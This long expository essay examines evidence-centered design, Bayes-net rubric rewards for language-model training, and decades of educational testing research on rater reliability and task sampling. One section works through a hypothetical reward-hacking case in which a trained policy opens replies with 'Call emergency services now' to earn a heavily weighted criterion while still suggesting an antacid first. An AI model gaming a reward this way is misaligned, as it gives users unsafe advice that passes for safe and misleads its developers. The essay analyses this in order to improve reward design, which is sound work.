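The hidden variable in a reward has to describe a single response, not the policy that wrote it. All the responses in a training group come from the same policy, so if the reward estimated the policy's ability, every response would receive the same number, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Yazdani and colleagues therefore propose a reward whose hidden variable is the quality of one response.

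In the worked case, then, a posterior of 0.67 means that the physicians would accept two thirds of the responses with that pattern of verdicts. It doesn't measure the policy. The policy that sends everyone to hospital can write an excellent response to a user who really is having a heart attack, and that response should be rewarded.

Because the reward scores each response on its own, the net also has to start from the prior each time. A test program carries its estimate of a student forward and updates it after each answer. A reward that did this would give a poor response a higher score if the policy had answered earlier prompts well.

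### Where the probabilities come from

In the fractions study, Mislevy and colleagues first guessed that students with all the skills a problem requires would answer it correctly about 80% of the time, and that other students would do so about 20% of the time. They gave each guess roughly the weight of 25 observations, then updated the guesses with the answers of 325 students. In the estimates they print for six problems, students with the skills succeed between 68% and 92% of the time, and students without all of them between 4% and 20%. The guesses were sensible on average but far off for particular problems.

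Some of the estimates remained uncertain, including the chance that a student who lacks basic fraction subtraction can still simplify fractions. Most of the students had the basic skill, and the net could only infer who lacked it, so the 325 sets of answers gave only about as much information about that chance as eight direct observations would have. Reward designers will have the same trouble with rare failures, which are often the ones they care about most.

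For the heart-attack case, a developer could ask the physicians to rate 200 responses without seeing the rubric. Suppose they accept 100 and reject 100, and 20 of the rejected responses meet criterion A. That gives the table's estimate of 0.2, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. The posterior for a response that meets only A could then be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.77. Even 0.59 is far above the posterior for a response that meets only B and C, so the ranking of those two would hold, but the ranking of patterns with closer posteriors might not.

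Nobody can repeat this for every criterion when each of several thousand prompts in a dataset has its own rubric. One solution is to share information among criteria of the same kind. Mislevy and colleagues do this for problems that call for the same skills, treating each problem's probabilities as variations on a common pattern. A competency model lets us group rubric criteria in the same way because it records which skill each criterion belongs to.

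Another solution is to predict the numbers from the wording, as Yazdani and colleagues do with a neural network. An analysis reported in Mislevy's *Test Theory Reconceived* is somewhat encouraging. It covered 63 tasks from a literacy survey that asked young adults to use forms, tables and maps. Features such as the document's complexity and how directly the question matched the text accounted for about 80% of the variation in difficulty. But those tasks were written to a common design, and the people answering them were not changing in response to their scores.

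### Probabilities go out of date during training

Suppose training on the net's reward teaches the policy to open nearly every reply with "Call emergency services now", even when the reply then suggests trying an antacid first. Unskilled responses now meet A 85% of the time instead of 20%. Nothing else has changed, and half of the responses are still skilled.

The old net still gives 0.85 to a response that meets all three criteria. The correct calculation compares 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 with 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.417, which gives 0.58. For a response that meets only A, the old net gives 0.67 and the correct figure is 0.32. A's correct weight in the log odds has fallen from 3.58 to 0.46, slightly below the weights of B and C, but the reward still uses 3.58.

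The net may well have sped this up. A accounts for a third of the available reward with equal weights and more than three quarters with the weights that the net implies, so the policy gains most by learning to produce A. A criterion gets a large weight because unskilled responses seldom meet it, but that weight is based on responses written before anyone rewarded the criterion. The probability table shows how well a criterion separates good responses from bad ones, not how hard it is to fake. Designers have to work out how hard it is to fake from the earlier, prose stage of ECD, where they list the ways a response could meet a criterion without the competence.

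Mislevy gives an educational example of the same problem. An examiner learns much more from a reading test based on a particular book if they know whether the students were already familiar with it. Suppose the examiner asks, and 15% of the students who know the book say that they don't. A net can allow for that error and be right on average. But a weak answer counts less against a student who doesn't know the book, so when the stakes are high, every student gains by claiming not to know it, and the 15% figure no longer holds.

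The obvious repair is to re-estimate the probabilities during training, as Yazdani and colleagues do, but estimates based on verdicts alone can mislead. In the invented case, the share of responses that meet A rises from 55% to 87.5%. The same rise would occur if the probabilities had not changed and the share of skilled responses had risen from 50% to 96%. Only B and C distinguish the two explanations. The share meeting each would stay at 75% if the policy had only learned to meet A without the skill, and would rise to nearly 80% if it had really improved. It takes about 500 responses to tell that gap from chance, and even that many would not be enough if the policy has meanwhile learned to number its steps. Fresh ratings from the physicians would show which explanation is right much sooner. Among 100 current responses that they reject, about 85 would meet A, compared with 20 before.

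Testing programs deal with a milder form of this problem by continually adding new questions, because old ones seem easier than they are once examinees share them. Mislevy and colleagues show how 100 students' answers to old questions can help calibrate new ones that they answer at the same time. Developers could similarly retire a criterion that the policy has learned to imitate and write another for the same skill. The competency model specifies what the replacement has to show. The policy could still learn to imitate the replacement, much as schools can raise scores by drilling students in the form of a familiar exam.

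### Competences that nobody listed

Mislevy warns that in a net "only possibilities built into the model can end up with positive probabilities", and he illustrates this with the assassination of John F. Kennedy. A committee of the US House of Representatives assigned a 95% probability to the proposition that four shots were fired, based on a recording thought to come from a police motorcycle at the scene. The sounds did match four shots better than any other number. Then a rock drummer noticed that words a sheriff was known to have spoken more than a minute after the shooting were faintly audible in the same stretch of the recording. The calculation had not included the possibility that the recording was of something else.

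Mislevy describes two safeguards. Designers can add a catch-all state that becomes more probable when the answers fit none of the expected patterns, or they can calculate how unusual each set of answers is under the model and examine the most unusual ones by hand. Both would help find odd combinations of verdicts in a rubric reward, but they would miss a response that meets A, B and C and also makes a dangerous false statement about the user's blood thinners. No criterion concerns other drugs, so the verdicts for that response look ordinary.

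The net reveals when no criterion bears on a listed skill, directly or through another skill, because that skill's probability stays at the prior for every response, but it cannot reveal a skill that nobody listed. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* acknowledges that combining verdicts through a graph cannot recover criteria missing from the rubric, and *RubricCraft* (2026) notes that once a rubric is used as a reward, the policy is optimized toward the rubric's defects.

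### Errors among the best responses

The worked net also cannot distinguish an excellent response from an acceptable one, because its hidden skill has only two values. Every response that meets all three criteria gets 0.85, so more of each group will tie at that score as the policy improves. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors at the top of the scale do the most damage.

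Their argument starts from a standard form of the training objective, which maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number β sets the size of the penalty, and a small β means strong optimization. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is its reward. Zhang and colleagues measure true quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that the starting model's responses are spread evenly along it. They also assume that a faulty reward puts responses in the wrong order but spreads its scores just as evenly. The average true quality after training is then a weighted average,

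$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{\exp(u/\beta)}{\int_0^1 \exp(v/\beta)\,dv}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response whose reward is *u*, and $w(u)$ is the weight that training gives to that reward. The exponential makes high rewards dominate. With β at 0.2, a response with a reward of 1 counts 12 times as much as one with 0.5 and 148 times as much as one with 0.

The formula shows how much the location of an error matters. The starting model's average quality is 0.50, and training changes it as follows:

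| Reward | Moderate optimization (β = 0.2) | Strong optimization (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks every response correctly | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Ranks the worse half in reverse | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Ranks the better half in reverse | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Reversing the ranking of the worse half of responses barely harms the result, whereas reversing the better half does real harm, which grows with harder optimization. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their curves that a reward that correctly ranks only the best 10% of responses comes close to the ideal result at moderate optimization, and that ranking the best 40% correctly is nearly as good as ranking them all.

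The theory assumes that reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good responses must receive the same reward. It therefore doesn't cover construct-irrelevant variance, such as a bonus for length or for numbered steps. The analysis shows where on the quality scale a ranking error does harm, but not how much harm comes from rewarding something other than quality.

The experiments test a way of making rubrics better at distinguishing among high-scoring answers. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then revised it to distinguish two answers to that prompt. Both answers came from either a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, or a better one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fullest version used answers from 16 leading models and repeatedly compared the two that scored highest under the current rubric. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, on each set of rubrics.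 They measured how often GPT-4.1 judged the trained model's answers better than those of Qwen3-8B, and also scored the trained model on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics curated by experts.

| Rubrics used in medical training | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Revised with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Revised with one better pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
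| Revised with four better pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Revised with four better and more varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The win rate in finance followed the same trend, rising from 37.2% to 49.6%. In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained on the most fully revised rubrics also declined, but much later.

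The HealthBench scores are better evidence than the win rates, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues added answers from the stronger model to the training data of an ordinary preference-based reward model. The win rate rose from 26.8% to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score stayed at 0.30. The researchers suspect the reward model had learned superficial features that appeal to a judge.

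They also checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. On pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% with the initial rubrics to 47.9% with the fullest revision. On pairs from the weaker base model, it rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. Ties counted as errors, which partly explains the low figures for strong answers. The gains fit the theory imperfectly, because four pairs from the single better model produced slightly higher agreement on strong answers (49.2%) than the more varied pairs did but led to a weaker policy.

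In one published example, two answers about a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye both scored 18 out of 20. Both had the right diagnosis and called it an emergency. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met. After this and other revisions to the rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

None of this used a competency model. The new criteria came from differences between answers, and a difference between two strong answers can be trivial. Zhang and colleagues also combined verdicts with a weighted average throughout so that only the criteria would vary, and they acknowledge that this is not the best method. Designers using ECD could start from the same pairs of strong answers and ask which part of the competence each difference is evidence for. The imaging criterion would be easy to justify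 because a doctor has to confirm the diagnosis, but the two points that the same revised rubric gives for a medical disclaimer would be harder to justify.

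## What testing programs built with evidence-centered design have shown

Testing organizations have used ECD for more than twenty years, in exams for college credit, state science tests, simulations of computer networks and a physics game. Their work shows that large teams can follow the method and that it can expose a flaw in the plan for a test. The work is much weaker evidence that the method produces better tests than the same people would have made without it.

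Claims that ECD works rest on evidence of validity, evidence of efficiency, and testimony from designers. Evidence of validity concerns the scores, such as whether they agree with a separate measure of the same skill. Evidence of efficiency concerns the work of building a test, such as how many hours it took or how much of it designers could reuse. Designers' testimony that the method helped them is the easiest kind to find. Designers notice problems that outsiders miss, but they have often spent years on the method and rarely know how their test would have turned out without it.

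### The Advanced Placement exams

The Advanced Placement (AP) program offers American high-school students college-level courses, each with an exam scored from 1 to 5. Almost all colleges give credit or placement for a high enough score, usually at least 3. In 2002 the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, criticized AP exams for overemphasizing facts and procedures and for drawing too little on research into learning. The College Board, which owns the program, began redesigning its science and history exams in 2005. Huff, Nichols and Schneider (2025), in *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments*, call the redesign a compelling example of how to define a construct.

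The council had complained about construct underrepresentation before the redesign began. The AP case therefore shows how designers can use ECD to repair a known gap, but it doesn't show that ECD would have found the gap.

By 2009 the College Board was using evidence-centered design (ECD) to revise 13 Advanced Placement exams: four in science, three in history and six in world languages. Subject experts and test designers wrote claims about what students should be able to do, listed the evidence that would support each claim, and described typical performance at scores of 3, 4 and 5. In *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design and the Advanced Placement Program*, the psychometrician Robert Brennan (2010) reviewed four articles about the process. He found the effort impressive and expected it to support better inferences from the scores. But he called the articles "notably lacking in data" on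 whether ECD works, since the first redesigned exams had not yet been given.

He also pointed out that the AP program could not apply ECD in full. An exam usually had to fit into three hours, free-response questions had to contribute 40 to 60% of the score, and one person generally marked each answer. The program reported a single number from 1 to 5, however detailed the argument about a student's skills was. Some of these constraints were financial, but many were features that teachers, colleges or the public were extremely unwilling to change.

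The College Board chose ECD partly for comparability, so that a score of 4 would represent the same achievement every year. Brennan thought ECD would probably make successive versions of an exam more alike. They would still need equating, a statistical adjustment for differences in difficulty. AP equating depended on repeating some multiple-choice questions from one version to another, but no free-response questions were repeated. If the free-response questions test different skills from the multiple-choice questions, as most observers of the program believe, an unusually hard set could lower students' scores without any sign of it in the results on the repeated questions.

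The practical evidence from the redesign was mostly testimony. In one of the four articles, the designers reported that subject experts faced a steep learning curve and that everyone struggled to decide how specific a claim should be. They judged that closer links among curriculum, teaching and exam largely made up for this. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a federal award of $198,442 to the University of Illinois at Chicago for a more independent check. The researchers wanted to know how faithfully item writers could carry out ECD. They planned to review draft biology and chemistry questions, examine pilot data, interview staff and study students as they worked through the questions. Fidelity to the method is worth establishing first, but it does not show whether the method helps.

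Brennan was most critical of the idea that ECD builds validity into a test in advance. He saw some truth in it but thought any broad claim of that sort was largely unsubstantiated, because validity concerns what people conclude from scores, not how carefully someone wrote the questions. For example, a college that gives credit for a 4 in biology assumes the student has learned what its own course teaches. The college could test that assumption by checking how such students do in the next biology course.

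### Two skills that one science test could not separate

The Principled Assessment Design for Inquiry (PADI) project built software for applying ECD. Designers record design patterns and technical specifications in online forms, and a scoring engine can estimate several skills at once. In *Using the Principled Assessment Design in Inquiry (PADI) System*, Vendlinski, Haertel and colleagues (2013) say that development began in 2001 or 2002 and that the system became fully operational in 2007. They write that reusing components makes tests more consistent and speeds up development, but warn that the system can confuse newcomers.

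BioKIDS, a biodiversity curriculum, was one of PADI's partners. Its designers wanted to measure how well sixth-graders can build a scientific explanation, which they defined as a claim backed by evidence. The designers drew up a grid with three levels of inquiry skill and three levels of biological knowledge, according to a project report from SRI International, the research institute that led PADI. Most tasks fell on the diagonal, where the demands on both rise together.

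| Level | What the student has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, simple | Match evidence to a claim that the task supplies | Three birds eat berries at the same times of day but in different parts of the trees. What supports the conclusion that they won't compete for food? |
| Step 2, moderate | Choose a claim and support it, with prompts | Does a fly belong with the insects in one group or the spiders in the other? Name two physical characteristics that decided it. |
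| Step 3, complex | Produce both the claim and the evidence unaided | A disease kills all the small fish in a pond. What happens to the algae, and why? |

The designers had not planned to leave the other cells nearly empty. They could easily write step 1 tasks at any level of biology, but could hardly write an authentic step 3 task that did not also require biological knowledge. A student who fails the pond question may be unable to construct an explanation, or may not know what small fish eat. The designers admitted that the test confounded the two skills, and analysed the results as if there were a single ability.

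This is probably the best example in the PADI work of what ECD can do for criteria. Someone writing a few good biology questions might never have noticed the problem, because each question looks reasonable on its own. The grid made the problem obvious but didn't solve it, and the designers had to accept a less specific claim about what the scores meant.

The BioKIDS scoring rules also show a useful way for rubrics to discourage students from listing every feature that comes to mind. On the fly question, a student earns two points for naming two correct characteristics and nothing incorrect, but only one point if they add a wrong characteristic. The separate point for the claim does not discourage guessing, since a student who circles a group at random will get it half the time.

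In fall 2003, more than 2,000 students at 16 high-poverty urban schools took part in the curriculum and took a 16-question test before and after it. The designers had adapted seven questions from older tests and written nine to the new specifications. They compared each question's intended level with its difficulty as measured by a Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory that places students and questions on one scale. If step 3 questions had turned out easier than step 1 questions, that would have been evidence against the theory behind the grid.

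The analysis used 100 randomly chosen students because the free version of the software could not handle more, so the estimated success rate on a question could be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. That is precise enough to distinguish very easy questions from very hard ones. A bigger limitation is that the biology, the inquiry and often the answer format all became harder together, so the questions could line up in exactly the predicted order even if the inquiry levels had no effect on difficulty.

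A Dutch project dealt with this better. Its researchers took 353 existing questions about right of way at intersections from the theory exam for car drivers. They coded features intrinsic to the traffic problem separately from features of its presentation, then checked how well both predicted each question's statistics. The intrinsic features explained a substantial share of the variation in difficulty and in discrimination (how sharply a question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones). This supports the task model, because it suggests that questions are hard for reasons connected with driving. It does not show whether people who pass the exam give way correctly on the road.

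Minnesota's science test, a large state program, also used PADI's tools. Snow, Fulkerson and colleagues (2010) argue that ECD can improve both the test's validity and the efficiency of developing it. The project produced 14 technical reports, on topics including design patterns for experiments and systems thinking, research on expert item writers, and a software "wizard" for writing scenarios. None of the titles listed in SRI International's *Publications from ECDLarge* refers to a comparison with the state's ordinary way of developing questions. The project did produce reusable forms, but finding out whether they saved money would require comparing the hours spent per usable question with and without them.

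### Simulations and games

ECD's designers intended it for complex performances from the start, and it differs most from ordinary test writing when it is used to build simulations. NetPASS, developed for Cisco's computer networking courses, asked students to design, set up and troubleshoot networks. A complicated evidence model might be worthwhile for troubleshooting because a working network doesn't show how a student repaired it. One student might isolate the fault by testing one part of the network at a time, while another changes settings at random until the connection returns, and only a record of their actions can distinguish them.

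Mislevy and Haertel list Cisco and Educational Testing Service among the organizations that have implemented ECD. A technology company's decision to use the method is some evidence that it is practical outside a research project. It doesn't show whether students with high NetPASS scores repair real networks better. Testing that would require comparing the scores with the students' work on live equipment or with ratings from instructors who had not seen the scores.

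Physics Playground, a game from Valerie Shute's research group, applies the same approach to middle-school physics. Students solve puzzles by drawing simple machines, and the software logs what they do. One process extracts evidence from the log, and another uses it to update a Bayes net's estimate of each student's understanding. Shute calls this stealth assessment because it feels like play to students. She writes that the estimates become more accurate as students generate more evidence, and that the approach could not exist without ECD.

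The first statement is true if the evidence model is sound. If a student can solve many puzzles by trial and error, a longer log will make the Bayes net's estimates more certain without making them correct. One way to check the model is to give students an outside physics test, since those the game rates highly should also do well on it. Shute's essay explains the logic of the method but does not report a correlation between game ratings and outside test scores.

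Random error in the game's estimates and the outside test lowers the correlation between them. If each had a reliability of 0.7, where 1 means no random error, the expected correlation would be only 0.7 even if both measured exactly the same understanding. An observed 0.4 would therefore indicate a stronger relationship than it appears to. It would support the scores, but not necessarily the use of a Bayes net to produce them. If a plain count of solved puzzles also correlated at 0.4 with the test, the net would have added nothing to the prediction, though it might still show a teacher which concept a student had misunderstood.

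### Tests for students with significant cognitive disabilities

Dynamic Learning Maps is a system of state tests for students with significant cognitive disabilities, who cannot take the standard tests. Its designers start from maps of how skills build on one another, which serve much the same purpose as a competency model. Irrelevant difficulty is a particular danger for these students, because a question meant to test science can easily end up testing whether they can see a diagram or hold a pencil.

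Bechard, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Evidence-Centered Design to Develop Learning Maps-Based Assessments*, acknowledge that evidence-based approaches can be slow, expensive and complicated. To address this, they used a task template that builds the requirements of evidence-centered design into a form that supports test development. Templates could plausibly reduce the work, particularly when many authors write short tasks for many skills. However, the existence of a template does not show how much work it saves, and any mistake in the underlying map carries over to every task that uses the template.

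*Making Science Accessible to Students with Significant Cognitive Disabilities* describes how a consortium of four states built a science test by combining ECD with Universal Design for Learning, a set of principles for giving students different ways to take in material and respond to it. The states wrote 43 alternate standards and a test for each of three grade spans, then tried out 251 items on 1,606 students. The evidence for the standards concerned whether they suited these students and stayed faithful to the general science framework. Such evidence bears directly on coverage, which also matters when judging a rubric's criteria. But any careful method might produce faithful standards, so the project doesn't isolate what ECD contributed.

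### The missing comparison

Brennan suggested holding ECD to its own rule that every claim needs evidence. The claims he wanted tested included that ECD produces more comparable versions of a test, makes scores easier to interpret, and is cost-effective. He proposed a "bake-off" in which ECD and one or more traditional approaches would each be used to build at least two versions of the same test. The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach had suggested a similar "duplicate-construction experiment" in 1971. Brennan knew of no testing program that had run such an experiment, and he thought it would probably be impractical for an exam program as complex as AP.

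Such a comparison would certainly be expensive. Suppose scores from the traditional test correlate at 0.60 with later college grades and scores from the ECD test at 0.65. Researchers would need about 2,300 students per test, in separate groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need several design teams for each method, because with only one team each, they couldn't tell whether the difference came from the method or the team, no matter how many students they tested.

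Without such a comparison, it is hard to attribute an ECD test's good results to ECD. Teams that adopt it tend to have more research funding, contact with subject experts and time for revision than typical item writers, and any of these could improve a test. There is still little comparative evidence on the same construct, so the case for ECD depends mostly on the reasoning behind it and the judgement of specialists.

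Many specialists favour evidence-centered design (ECD), but their endorsements are not outcome data. The National Academies' *Developing Assessments for the Next Generation Science Standards* (2014) lists ECD as one of the two approaches considered most appropriate for designing individual science tasks. CIRCL, a research network for learning technology, states in a primer that ECD reduces trial and error and "leads to better measures". *Considerations for Advancing Research on Competency-Based Assessment in K–12 Education* (Ober, Williams and Courey, 2026) recommends ECD for new school assessments. Educational Testing Service, where ECD originated, sponsored that work.

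### Costs and complaints

The fullest account of ECD's drawbacks is by Michael Zieky, a supporter who worked in test development at Educational Testing Service when ECD arrived there. In *An introduction to the use of evidence-centered design in test development*, Zieky (2014) recalls skepticism and some resentment among experienced colleagues. They complained about wasting time documenting things that "everybody knows", and outside subject experts regarded the method as "overkill". Some advocates added to the resentment by calling the approach "principled assessment design", which implied that everyone else's work was unprincipled. The extra work began immediately, but the benefits took time to appear, and developers needed several years to become comfortable with the method.

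Brennan's more technical objection is that many innovative tests have failed because rules for scoring complex work are hard to write, and naming an evidence model does not make this easier. He adds that the more elaborate measurement models are hard to explain and need extensive pilot studies. He also found that ECD does relatively little to address generalization (whether performance on these tasks predicts performance on other tasks) and extrapolation (whether it predicts performance outside the test).

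Supporters reply that much of the cost is an investment. Zieky argues that changing a plan is cheaper than replacing questions that a program has already paid for, and that good documentation makes it easier to write equivalent questions later. He reports that ECD had become routine at Educational Testing Service by 2014. It spread more slowly elsewhere. Huff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the practices researchers recommend for test design were still "frustratingly, emergent rather than commonplace". They consider conventional practice fragmented, with little contact between the team that writes the questions and the team that analyses the data. But uptake may have been slow because many programs looked at the method and decided that it wasn't worth the price.

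Language models may reduce the work that ECD requires. Yang and colleagues (2026) used several models together to write test items under ECD, and concluded that the combination can support design at scale but that human expertise is still essential. Faster drafting would mostly reduce paperwork. People who know the subject would still have to observe experts and decide what a response proves.

Zieky considers ECD least useful for an established test whose developers only need more questions like the existing ones, because they made the important decisions long ago. He finds it more useful for a redesign with few constraints, and most useful when developers have little experience of measuring the construct. He warns against promising that ECD will make item writing effortless or remove the need to try out questions. Following parts of the method that a project does not need wastes time.

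### Whether the criteria get better

The testing record gives moderate support to the idea that writing down the competence helps designers of reward rubrics notice gaps and confusions, which is a modest version of the claim about better criteria. BioKIDS is one example, and the AP redesign shows that the approach can work across more than a dozen subjects. Zieky's advice is also encouraging for rubrics, because few people have long experience measuring the quality of a language model's open-ended answers.

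The record does not show that criteria derived through evidence-centered design (ECD) are better than those a skilled author would write in the same time without a competency model. ECD also leaves open which competence to model. Ober and colleagues compare the skills that two American states want their schools to develop. North Carolina lists seven, including empathy and adaptability, and Utah lists thirteen, including service, respect, and financial literacy. Both lists include communication and critical thinking, but a test that covered one state's list would leave out part of the other's.

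Brennan's bake-off would be far easier to run on rubrics than on exams. Several authors could write rubrics from a competency model while others, with the same time and source material, wrote them directly. A judge could then apply every rubric to the same responses, and researchers could compare the scores with experts' blind ratings. No one would have to take two three-hour exams, and researchers could recruit enough authors to separate the effect of the method from that of each author's skill.

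## Studies of rubric scoring in education, by people and by language models

An experiment from October 2026 partly makes the comparison that Brennan wanted. A language model scored 1,500 school essays using either an ordinary prompt or one designed through ECD, and it agreed with human raters more often with the ECD prompt. Older research on human raters gives reasons for caution about this result. Trained people can apply a rubric consistently and still produce misleading scores, and a student's score on one task poorly predicts their performance on the next.

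### Agreement between raters

A simple test of a scoring rubric is whether two people who use it give the same work the same mark. In 2007 Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they have separate criteria, cover a specific topic, and come with example responses or training for raters. They also concluded that using a rubric doesn't alone make a judgement valid. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, likewise found that raters with a rubric tend to interpret students' work similarly, and called for more attention to validity.

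Raters can easily agree on a criterion that isn't valid. Any two raters would agree on whether a response is longer than 300 words, for example, but length has almost nothing to do with whether medical advice is safe. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) describes an experiment in which people graded a piece of writing once with a rubric and once without. The mechanics of the writing affected their grades more than its content did, even when they had the rubric.

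### How a rubric's layout can shape the scores

Most classroom rubrics are grids with a row for each criterion, a column for each level of quality, and the same number of levels for every criterion. Humphry and Heldsinger studied a rubric of this kind in Western Australia's state tests, where about 200 trained raters a year scored stories by some 87,000 children. The rubric had nine criteria, including spelling, vocabulary and an overall judgement, and seven of them used the same scale from 0 to 7.

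The total scores bunched around 9, 18 and 27 points, the totals for straight 1s, straight 2s and straight 3s. About 55% of the children received the same mark on at least seven of the nine criteria. Reading and mathematics scores for the same children had no such peaks. In one large high school, about 40% of the students scored within a five-point range on the 60-point scale, so teachers could learn little about how those students differed from the test results.

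The researchers first suspected a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a piece of work influences every mark. They had 27 raters score 632 stories, with each rater marking only one criterion. Nine people marked each story, and none knew the others' marks. The pattern remained, which ruled out a single rater's general impression as the main cause.

They then noticed that the descriptions of the levels overlapped. A story with a beginning and a complication earned a 2 for form, but such a story will almost always have two connected ideas, which earned a 2 for organization. Rewording the levels to remove the overlap reduced the pattern only modestly in a trial with 300 stories.

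They finally abandoned the grid. A team compared about 100 pieces of writing and gave each criterion as many levels as they could distinguish, with seven for vocabulary but three for paragraphing. When raters used the new rubric on about 72,000 children's stories, the three peaks disappeared. The peaks had appeared in each of the five years before the change and in none of the three years after it.

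The layout probably explains much of the difference, but some criteria changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. For instance, the new rubric had no criterion called "purpose and audience" and added one for characterization and setting. Scores from the new rubric correlated at 0.92 with a scale built by 20 judges who compared pieces of writing in pairs. That is good evidence for the new rubric, but Humphry and Heldsinger report no such figure for the old one.

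The new rubric scored slightly lower on a standard index of internal reliability (0.94, down from 0.96). Humphry and Heldsinger explain that rating habits of this kind inflate the index. If a rater gives the same mark on all nine criteria, the criteria agree perfectly but provide no more information than a single mark. A developer who chooses the AI rubric whose criteria agree most closely could therefore choose the worse rubric.

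Rubrics made of yes-or-no criteria don't use the grid, but a developer who asks a judge to mark accuracy, completeness and tone from 1 to 5 does. The trial with one criterion per rater also suggests that sending each criterion to the judge separately may not be enough. This stops one verdict from influencing the next, but it can't remove overlap that the rubric's author wrote into the criteria.

### Why a few tasks are not enough

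Even an excellent rubric can give a poor estimate of a student's ability if the student does only one or two tasks. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) measured the size of this error in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, using generalizability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in scores among its sources. These sources include lasting differences between students, differences between raters, and the person-by-task interaction, which arises when one student does better on task A and another does better on task B. This interaction is separate from the fact that some tasks are harder for everyone.

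In one of the researchers' science tests, children investigated which paper towel soaks up the most water and which surroundings sow bugs prefer. Some children did well on the towel task and badly on the bug task, while others did the reverse. The researchers compared this test with two other school tests and with two American military tests in which examiners watched people do parts of their jobs.

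| Assessment | Share of score variation from the person-by-task interaction | Tasks needed for a dependable score |
|---|---|---|
| Science investigations | 82% | 23 |
| Mathematics problems | 49% | 15 |
| California state science test | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinists' work | 60% | 17 |
| Marine riflemen's work | 55% | 35 |

The raters contributed almost nothing to the variation in any of the five, and Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained rater may be enough. "Dependable" here means a generalizability coefficient of about 0.80. When raters add no appreciable error, the coefficient for ranking students is approximately

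$$G = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2 / n}$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between students, $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance due to the interaction and leftover error, and *n* is the number of tasks. With one task, the science test had a coefficient of 0.15. A second task would raise it to 0.26, and 23 tasks would raise it to 0.80. A second rater would barely change it.

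The 82% figure is less certain than the others because it comes from about 50 students and only two tasks. The military figures are less open to this doubt because the riflemen did 35 tasks, ranging from first aid to setting up a helicopter landing zone. The person-by-task interaction was also the largest source of error among nearly identical tasks, such as working out which electrical parts were inside each of six sealed boxes.

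Later work partly changed this explanation. Students usually do each task only once, so a score that looks specific to the task may partly reflect how the student happened to perform that day. When Shavelson and colleagues had 26 students repeat two tasks about five months apart, the stable person-by-task interaction accounted for 32% of the variation. Another 59% came from students who did better on one task in May and on the other in October. In a 1999 follow-up, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, the researchers accepted that both effects matter. Grouping similar tasks therefore might not make scores more accurate, because it doesn't reduce students' inconsistency between occasions.

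These results suggest that a developer with an excellent rubric for 20 heart-attack prompts should usually write more prompts before refining the rubric further. A better rubric makes the verdicts on those 20 prompts more accurate, but it doesn't show how the language model would handle a twenty-first. A task model doesn't specify how many prompts to write for each combination of features, and the results with the sealed boxes suggest that one prompt per combination will rarely be enough.

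Suppose a developer evaluating a model can score at most 800 responses, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the standard deviation of scores is 0.3 between prompts and 0.3 between repeated responses to the same prompt. Eight responses to each of 100 prompts would give an average score with a standard error of 0.032. One response to each of 800 prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.015.

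Training can't spread its responses over as many prompts, because GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt. The number of prompts also matters in training because the policy gets no practice in situations the prompts leave out. The figures in the table may not hold for language models, which could be more or less consistent than schoolchildren. But developers can measure a model's consistency far more easily than a school can measure its pupils', by sampling many responses to each prompt and separating the effect of the prompt from chance.

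### Essay scoring with and without ECD

*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ECD could improve the instructions given to a language model for scoring essays. The study used 500 essays from each of grades 6, 7 and 8 in a southeastern American state. In the grade 6 task, students read a story told by a babysitter and retold it from another character's point of view. Two trained raters had scored every essay from 0 to 4 with a holistic rubric, which gives a single overall mark, and they agreed on the exact score about 91% of the time.

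GPT-OSS-120B then scored each essay under six prompts, a plain version and an ECD version of each of three types. The zero-shot prompts contained the task and the rubric but no examples. The few-shot prompts added five scored essays, one at each level. The chain-of-thought prompts listed steps for the model to work through before deciding on a score.

The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the model's errors with those expected by chance:

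$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that people scored *i* and the model scored *j*, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. An error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With the plain few-shot prompt, the squared errors for grade 6 added up to 448, compared with about 1,492 expected by chance, so kappa was 0.70.

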